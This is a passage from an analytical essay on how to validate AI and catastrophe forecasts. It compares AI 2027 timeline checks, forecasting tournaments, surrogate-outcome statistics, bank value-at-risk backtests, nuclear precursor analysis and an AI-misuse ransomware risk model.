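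Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered result with several simpler methods. Extending recent trends in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending the levels of automation at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. These methods draw heavily on evidence from one company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

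The filtered model was filtered to fit METR's figure, so that figure can no longer test it. Later outcomes still can, and the first will arrive soon. If there is no superhuman researcher by the end of February 2027, that will be only mild evidence against a model that put the chance of one by then at 50%. The evidence will be much stronger if there is still none by the end of 2027.

### The opposite verdict from inside OpenAI and Google

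Lifland and colleagues found reality ahead of *AI 2027*, but Naam concluded in the same month that it was far behind. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His benchmark-based estimates were about six hours for Google and nearly nine hours for OpenAI. By this measure, *AI 2027*'s original task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

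METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers. Dividing Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 by that factor leaves a gap of roughly 2 to 8 times, which is still a substantial miss.

A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, the trend overstates the growth rate for real work, and the delay will keep increasing. But the trend implies only a 2.2-fold increase over those four months, and staff may give AI harder or vaguer work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate. Google has published data for only one period, so its data can't confirm the slower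 growth.

The two verdicts could both be correct, because they concern different outcomes at different companies. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam measured how long a task AI at OpenAI and Google could reliably complete alone. METR learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that reliably handles ten-minute jobs can save a lot of time if researchers give it hundreds of them.

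In that case, *AI 2027* made two errors that partly cancelled out. It overestimated the length of the tasks AI would do by itself, and underestimated how much AI would speed up research without doing long tasks. Its early lead on acceleration would be poor evidence for what it predicts next, because the later chapters depend on AI taking over the research entirely. Naam's data are more relevant to that step, and METR's to how fast systems are improving now. A better test of the scenario would need both measurements from the same company over the same months.

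## Does accuracy over months predict accuracy over decades?

If the people who forecast AI best over a few months were also best over decades, we could use short-range records to choose between long-range forecasts now. A proper check requires short-range and long-range scores for the same forecasters. For AI, only the short-range scores exist so far, and most of them come from tournaments and surveys.

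### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the AI Progress Tournament from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one forecast. The tournament had 111 questions, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

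Across all 69 questions, the combined forecasts showed no bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that. Some questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

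A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero on Metaculus's log score, and higher scores are better. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the forecast horizon grew, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, an extra year could have lowered the score by 0.73 points, which is more than the tournament's average.

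The AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the end of 2025. The table shows the main results, as Epoch AI reported them:

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
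| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew 4.8-fold, and many respondents assumed it would triple at most. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

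Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its systems. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three ratings from one company are little evidence of how accurate the respondents are.

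About half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the other respondents but were about equally accurate. Their mean accuracy score on these questions was −0.014, against 0.059 for people with longer timelines (higher is better; p = 0.39 for the difference). Outcomes fell on both sides of the median forecasts, so predicting faster or slower progress gave no consistent advantage.

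More fundamentally, a year of benchmark results may not separate the two groups because they can disagree about what the results imply. As Epoch AI pointed out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can replace human workers. Lifland, whose timelines are short, differs crucially on this point from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, so benchmark scores alone cannot settle their disagreement.

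### Forecasting skill and beliefs about catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, came closer to testing the link between short and long forecasts. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

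| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same wave of better language models produced all four. If their correlation is 0.7, they carry about as much information as 1.3 independent results. Multiplying the logarithm of the Bayes factor by 1.3/4, a rough correction, reduces the factor to about 4.

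The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI because they generally expected technology to advance quickly, rather than because they understood AI better.

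Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on questions like these.

The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their record gives little reason to favor higher or lower estimates of those risks.

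The institute could easily have missed a weak relationship, because a score on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. If lasting skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.14, and a sample of 169 people would detect it less than half the time. The institute also measured what people believe about 2100, and nobody knows yet who is right. Short-range skill could therefore still predict long-range accuracy, even if skilled people disagree as much as everyone else.

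More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

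Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are rare in any field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reviewed forecasts over ten years or more and noted that vague wording often makes old ones impossible to score. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, collected some precise forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them after their 25-year forecast period ended, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

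In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same, and also forecast border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column gives the score for a rule that always predicts the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

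| Topic and forecast horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation had an advantage in forecasts five years ahead and still had one at 25 years. On average, they gave a 25-year probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not. Experts on borders had no advantage at any forecast horizon. This gives some support for using short-range records to judge long-range forecasts, since the experts who had an advantage early also had one later.

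The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in the period, and India and Pakistan held their tests within weeks of each other. The scores for different forecast horizons also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests count towards the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year scores for forecasts made in 1997, so being right about Pakistan improves a forecaster's score at all three horizons.

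A cleaner comparison would score only the later years. If someone gives an event a probability of *p*5 within 5 years and *p*25 within 25, the implied probability for the last 20 years, given that nothing happened in the first five, is

(*p*25 − *p*5) / (1 − *p*5)

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by one date and a 50% chance of happening by a later date. If it hasn't happened by the first date, the implied chance that it happens by the second is (50% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 37.5%. The same formula works for AI timelines. It would stop a forecaster from getting credit at a long horizon for an event that happened early.

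Tetlock and colleagues also had forecasts of nuclear war from 1997:

| Nuclear war within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because they gave lower probabilities and no war happened. But the two groups nearly agreed about the full century, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't change the long-range forecast.

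The agreement may also be partly due to an arithmetic error. If the yearly risk is constant, a 25-year risk of *f* compounds to 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴ over a century. The experts' 11% becomes about 37%, close to the 40% they gave, while the others' 18% becomes about 55%, well above their 42%. These figures are approximate because averages over many people do not compound exactly. People often underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, and anyone can check a long-range forecast for this mistake without waiting for the outcome.

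A single nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts a worse Brier score (0.85) than the others (0.73). Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a war, so the experts may have been lucky.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, that people had about a minute for each country, and that the scale had steps of 10%, which led to 65% of the answers being zero. They had also chosen quantities that change slowly, such as borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI capabilities have changed far more quickly.

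The most useful practical finding may be that averaging people's forecasts helped most over 25 years. Averaging probably helps more than picking people with good records. The top quarter of forecasters on short-range questions typically score about 1.3 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between short-range and long-range scores is 0.2, this group should be only about 0.25 standard deviations above average over the long range. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Picking people by their short-range scores would match that only if the correlation were about 0.8.

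### When can an early result stand in for a late one?

Short-range accuracy is a surrogate outcome when it is used to judge long-range forecasts, because it is an early measurement that stands in for a late one. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, because a cancer trial that measures tumour size finishes years before one that measures survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate requires. According to *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016), his requirement is that a valid test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome.

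Call the treatment W, the early measure S and the late outcome Y. The usual formal version of Prentice's condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

This means that once we know the early measure S, the treatment gives no further information about the late outcome Y. A strong correlation between S and Y is not enough to meet this condition.

To apply this to forecasting models, let W be the choice of model, S its loss over the first six months and Y its loss over ten years. An exponential curve and an accelerating curve can have the same loss over six months but very different losses over ten years. The choice of curve then still affects Y after S is known, so early loss is not a valid surrogate for choosing between them.

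The condition can fail in two main ways. The treatment may affect the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate, which *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes as common in practice. Or something unmeasured may influence both S and Y. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a product change can even raise short-term engagement while reducing how many customers stay, known as the surrogate paradox.

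Several early measures together are more likely to satisfy the condition than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by using each one's power to predict the late outcome. They need two datasets. One contains the early measures and the late outcome, and from it they estimate the index

μ(*s*) = E[Y | S = *s*]

which is the expected late outcome for someone with early results *s*. (They also include background characteristics such as age.) The other dataset is an experiment that has produced only early results so far. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

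Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional point in mathematics and 0.8 percentage points higher for each additional point in reading. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 percentage points.

This works only if people entered the treatment group at random, or as good as random, and if Prentice's condition holds. The link between early and late results must also be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They proved that the two datasets can't be used to test these assumptions together, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

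"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of data. It sets aside the later results from Riverside and predicts them using the link between early and late results at three other sites. The first six quarters were enough to get close to the true nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real nine-year outcomes, because the index of early results leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later careers.

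Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in many similar programmes. For AI, such a library could cover outcomes a year or two away, such as revenue or the share of companies using a system, but not yet outcomes decades away, because there are no past cases in which those are known.

### A benchmark that predicts revenue and still misleads

A benchmark can fail as a surrogate for economic impact. Suppose five companies each release two versions of an AI system. The second has had extra practice on problems that resemble the benchmark, which raises its score by 10 points but makes it no more useful to customers.

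| Company | Score, ordinary version | Score, practised version | Yearly value of either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | $4 billion |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | $8 billion |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | $10 billion |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | $12 billion |

Across the ten systems, the score accounts for 89% of the variation in value, and each extra point is associated with about $0.18 billion more in value a year. The score therefore predicts a system's value well. But using it as a surrogate for the effect of practice would suggest that 10 extra points from practice add $1.8 billion a year, when the true effect is zero.

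Prentice's condition fails because the type of training still predicts value once we know the score. At a score of 50, the ordinary version is worth $10 billion and the practised version is worth $8 billion. In a regression that includes the score, the coefficient on practice is −$2 billion.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who buy nothing. Adding the time people spend on the website reduces the problem. In the AI example, adding a score on private problems that practice doesn't improve would eliminate it, because the index would give that score all the weight and correctly estimate that practice adds nothing.

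The opposite error is just as easy to make. A company might increase its revenue by cutting prices or connecting its system to software that customers already use, but the index would measure that effect as zero because no benchmark score would change.

The survey and tournament results suggest that the relationship between benchmark scores and economic outcomes is not stable. In the Metaculus tournament, benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while economic indicators matched the forecasts or fell slightly short. In 2025, benchmark scores were mostly close to the forecasts, while revenue was nearly double the forecast. The two sets of economic questions differed, so this comparison is rough, but comparability looks doubtful even over a few years.

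### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Tournament organisers also cannot pay people for accuracy on a question whose answer will arrive in 2100, so forecasters have little reason to try hard. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to work out the true answer, because that is where they expect the other group's median to be.

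The method can go wrong if people expect little effort from each other. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, since nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If everyone knows that one of them always works hard, only agreement on the careful answer is stable.

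Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other group probably lacks. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it.

Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to ordinary (Brier) scoring, reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters, or no scoring. The participants answered forecasting questions that resolved within a month, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases. On the main measure, which used only each person's central forecast, the medians were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for no scoring (lower is better). On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, Brier scoring did significantly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61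 against −0.51).

The near-tie on the main measure is weaker evidence than it seems that Brier and reciprocal scoring work equally well. The average scores were −0.18 with Brier scoring, −0.12 with reciprocal scoring and zero with no scoring. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two runs from 0.08 in favour of reciprocal scoring to 0.20 against it, so reciprocal scoring's disadvantage could be as large as the whole benefit of Brier scoring, which was 0.18. In a rank test planned in advance, Karger and colleagues found reciprocal scoring better than no scoring, so the method probably motivates people, though perhaps less than scoring against real outcomes does.

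In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. It gave less support to a strict three-week stay-at-home order, which the teams thought would be the most effective single measure.

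The teams were much too optimistic about the death toll itself. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes submitted forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though usually only slightly.

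A little algebra shows why agreement can't reveal this kind of error. Let θ be the true answer, *c* an error that both groups share, and *u*A and *u*B their separate errors, which are independent and average zero:

*f*A = θ + *c* + *u*A

*f*B = θ + *c* + *u*B

The difference between the forecasts is *u*A − *u*B, so the expected squared difference is the variance of *u*A plus the variance of *u*B. The shared error *c* cancels, so two groups that read the same papers and trust the same trend could agree perfectly and both be wrong by decades.

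In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, but say that the gains in knowledge may be modest and may reach only one to five years ahead. Even within that range, the method could have rewarded a less accurate forecast about AI. Suppose that in 2022 organisers had used the superforecasters' 2.3% probability of AI achieving an Olympiad gold by July 2025 as the reference. A forecaster who copied it would have had a perfect reciprocal score, while one who reported 20% would have received a penalty of 0.03. After AI reached the gold-medal standard, the first forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.95, worse than the second's 0.64.

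## How can a risk model be tested when the event is rare or has never happened?

Most risk models concern events that people hope never to see, so the only record is usually a run of years without one. If a catastrophe has an annual probability of *p*, the chance of ten years without it is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten such years therefore give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the annual probability, which rules out very little. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 years without a catastrophe.

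Comparing two models takes less time, but it can still take decades. Ten years without a catastrophe have a 90% probability if the annual risk is 1% and a 35% probability if it is 10%, so they favour the 1% model by only 2.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 31 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would favour the 10% model by 10 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 24 years without one.

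These figures assume that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. The first assumption is wrong for AI, because its capabilities change every few months. Suppose one model predicts a constant risk of 0.5% a year, while another starts at 0.5% and doubles every year. Five years without the event would favour the constant model by only 1.14 to 1, even though the models predict very different risks for the sixth year, 0.5% and 16%. Independence is also doubtful. If ten countries all run the same software and face attackers with the same AI tools, observing them for one year is not equivalent to observing one country for ten years.

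### How banks test forecasts of rare losses

Banks have an easier version of this problem because they can check their risk forecasts against results every trading day. A bank forecasts its 99% value at risk, which is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exceedance.

In 1995 Paul Kupiec proposed a test that counts exceedances. With *x* exceedances in *n* days and a promised rate of *p*, the statistic is

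LR = 2 ln{[(1 − *x*/*n*)^(*n* − *x*) · (*x*/*n*)^*x*] / [(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*) · *p*^*x*]}

A likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the data at the observed rate of exceedances with their probability at the rate the model predicts. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In a year of 250 trading days, a 99% limit should be exceeded 2.5 times on average. Six exceedances give a statistic of 3.6, so the model passes, and seven give 5.5, so it fails. It also fails with zero, at 5.0, because the limit seems too cautious. But the usual critical value is unreliable when the expected count is so small. An accurate model has no exceedances in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects accurate models 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

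Kupiec's test does not account for when exceedances occur. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen added a test of whether they cluster, which compares the exceedance rate on days that follow an exceedance with the rate on other days. A model with five exceedances in a year passes Kupiec's test. But if three of the five fall on consecutive days, the rate is 2 in 5 on days that follow an exceedance and 3 in 244 on other days, and Christoffersen's statistic is 9.9, with a p-value of 0.002. Such a model may be right on average but raise its limit too slowly when conditions worsen. A model of AI-enabled crime could have the same fault if attacks surge after each new tool appears.

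The Basel Committee sets international banking standards. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* divides results for 250 days into three zones. Up to four exceedances is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. The multiplier that helps to set a bank's required capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2.0 in the red. The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none works well:

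| | Accurate model (1% exceedances) | Faulty model (2%) | Faulty model (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of five or more exceedances | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| Chance of ten or more exceedances | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

If exceedances occur twice as often as a model predicts, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result after a year of daily data. Detecting this error 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate, takes about 800 independent observations.

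AI risk modellers could borrow the idea of forecasting a limit that outcomes are expected to exceed fairly often, such as a monthly limit on losses from AI-assisted fraud that should be exceeded in one month out of ten. If losses actually exceeded the limit in one month out of five, about 70 independent months of data would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. That is slow but feasible, and weekly limits would be faster to test if the weeks were close to independent. Graded zones would also suit AI regulators, who will rarely have enough data for a simple pass or fail.

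However, passing such a test is little evidence that a model is right about catastrophes. Two models can both predict that losses exceed $10 million in 10% of months but give very different probabilities for larger losses. If the probability of exceeding a loss is inversely proportional to the square of its size, losses exceed $100 million in 0.1% of months. If the probability falls exponentially, they do so in one month out of ten billion. Counting the months when losses exceed $10 million can't show which model is right.

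Expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond the limit, does account for the size of those losses. Researchers can also adapt the encompassing regressions described earlier to test whether a second model improves a forecast of value at risk or expected shortfall. For a 99% value at risk, the appropriate loss function is 0.99 times the amount by which the outcome exceeds the limit, or 0.01 times the amount by which it falls short.

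Expected shortfall has no suitable loss function of its own, so *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* scores it jointly with value at risk. *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts* (2020) extends the approach to forecasts made several periods ahead. These tests need even more data than counting exceedances. Collecting just 50 losses beyond a 99% limit takes about 5,000 trading days, or 20 years. The tests are therefore of little use for AI catastrophes, though they might eventually work for frequent harms such as fraud.

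### Nuclear accidents and near misses

Nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating the risk of accidents that most of them will never see, mainly core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they map the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, estimate the probability of each failure from operating records, and combine these probabilities.

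In a simplified example, a nuclear plant loses grid power once every 20 years. Its backups are a diesel generator that fails 5% of the time and a steam-driven pump that fails 2% of the time. Core damage requires all three failures, so its frequency is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 20,000 per year. No single plant can test that number because, as *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out, it represents the expected time until an event that an operating reactor has typically never had.

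The world's reactors together provide a better test. The Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment from 1975, also put the frequency of core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. The lower count treats the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 as one event.

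This choice greatly affects the result. At the study's rate, the chance of at least three events in 15,000 reactor-years is 4%, while the chance of at least five in 10,000 is 0.02%. Since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. But an assessment that treats reactors as independent omits the danger that one event will cause several meltdowns. With three events, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's estimate. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic, but it does not establish by how much.

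The reference class is also open to dispute. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design from the American ones in the study. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that some nuclear experts consider every reactor unique, which would make an accident at one irrelevant to the others. If that objection were accepted, no accident could count as evidence against any risk assessment. The paper instead pools incidents by their cost in dollars, which gives more than three times as many accidents as studies based on the official severity scale. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* concludes that the frequency of events costing over $1 billion is underestimated about a hundredfold, though core damage is only one cause of such losses.

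Near misses provide evidence much faster. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, to study them. The NRC (1999) explains that its staff match the failures that occurred to accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. In the simplified plant, if the grid and the diesel both fail, only the pump can prevent core damage, so this conditional probability is 2%.

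If 100 plants like this one operate, the model predicts core damage once every 200 years, but a grid failure in which the diesel also fails once every four years. A decade or two of records can test the second prediction and update the model. Suppose the 5% failure rate for the diesel carries as much weight as one failure in 20 starts. If the next 20 starts include three failures, the combined record is 4 in 40, and the estimated failure rate rises to 10%. The estimated frequency of core damage then doubles to 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, although no accident has happened.

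In the simplified plant, adding up the conditional probabilities of all the near misses would give nearly three times the correct expected number of accidents. The total would count the same route to core damage once when the diesel fails, again when the pump fails, and again when both do.

Severe near misses are also rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that NRC staff evaluated 63,005 events and conditions for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded the programme's threshold of one in a million, 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000, and three exceeded 1 in 10. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so an estimate of that total depends mostly on them.

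Hunter also tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors with a p-value of 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. Hunter takes the lack of any significant increase as a sign that safety programmes are working, but the data are too sparse to firmly support that conclusion. Precursors involving failed diesel generators had just tied their three-year record of 16.

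The greatest weakness of precursor analysis is that failures may share a cause. If one in ten diesel failures in the simplified plant comes from a flood that also disables the pump, core damage becomes six times as likely, but the number of diesel failures stays the same. A model can therefore correctly predict the frequency of every common near miss and still badly underestimate the probability of the accident.

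### A ransomware model, input by input

AI risk models have no comparable record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who found validation among the least developed parts of the field. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are rarely documented. The paper recommends validating the parts of a model that can be checked, even if the whole model can't be.

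One of the most detailed candidates comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies through flaws in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The expected yearly loss without AI is

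10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The table shows where these inputs come from and how well anyone can measure them today. Ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input | Estimate | Basis | Measurable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (1 to 40) | Counts of known criminals, reduced by a chain of assumed shares | Very roughly |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | Three rough calculations | Poorly, since failed attempts rarely become public |
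| Chance of success | 6.4% | Estimates for nine steps of an attack | Partly, from staged attacks and investigations |
| Cost per successful attack | $0.8 million | Mainly surveys of victims | Yes, with reporting bias |
| AI capability | Scores on two hacking benchmarks | Test results | Yes |
| Effect of AI on the other inputs | Varies | Judgement of nine experts | Partly, from trials |

The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, such as 60% for getting in and 50% for running malicious code, so small errors can compound. If every step were a tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance would be 2.4 times as high.

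Some problems are visible without new data. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher results assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would rise to about 550 and 625. The 350 came from records suggesting about 35 successful attacks per group each year, but the model implies only 13.

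Murray and colleagues checked their result by scaling up the ransoms in this scenario to all ransomware criminals. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one outside estimate of $813 million in worldwide payments for 2024, which is useful evidence that the ransom total is not wildly wrong. But the model could have underestimated the number of attempts and overestimated the number of groups, and those errors could cancel out. Ransoms are also only a fifth of the modelled losses, and the comparison does not test the rest, which is the cost of recovery.

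The step from AI capability to harm is the hardest to check. Anyone with access to a system can measure its benchmark score in days, but no dataset shows how much a higher score increases crime. For the small-company ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues therefore asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

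The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although that AI could by definition solve the easier tasks too. In two scenarios, their estimates implied that current AI reduced the expected loss, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Checks like these can expose incoherent estimates, but passing them would not show that the estimates are right.

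*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated experts on questions with known answers by having them estimate the published success rates of AI systems on hacking benchmarks. It also checks whether they had memorised the results and compares their estimates with simple averages. This is a sensible minimum standard, but predicting benchmark scores well is weak evidence of skill at predicting how criminals behave.

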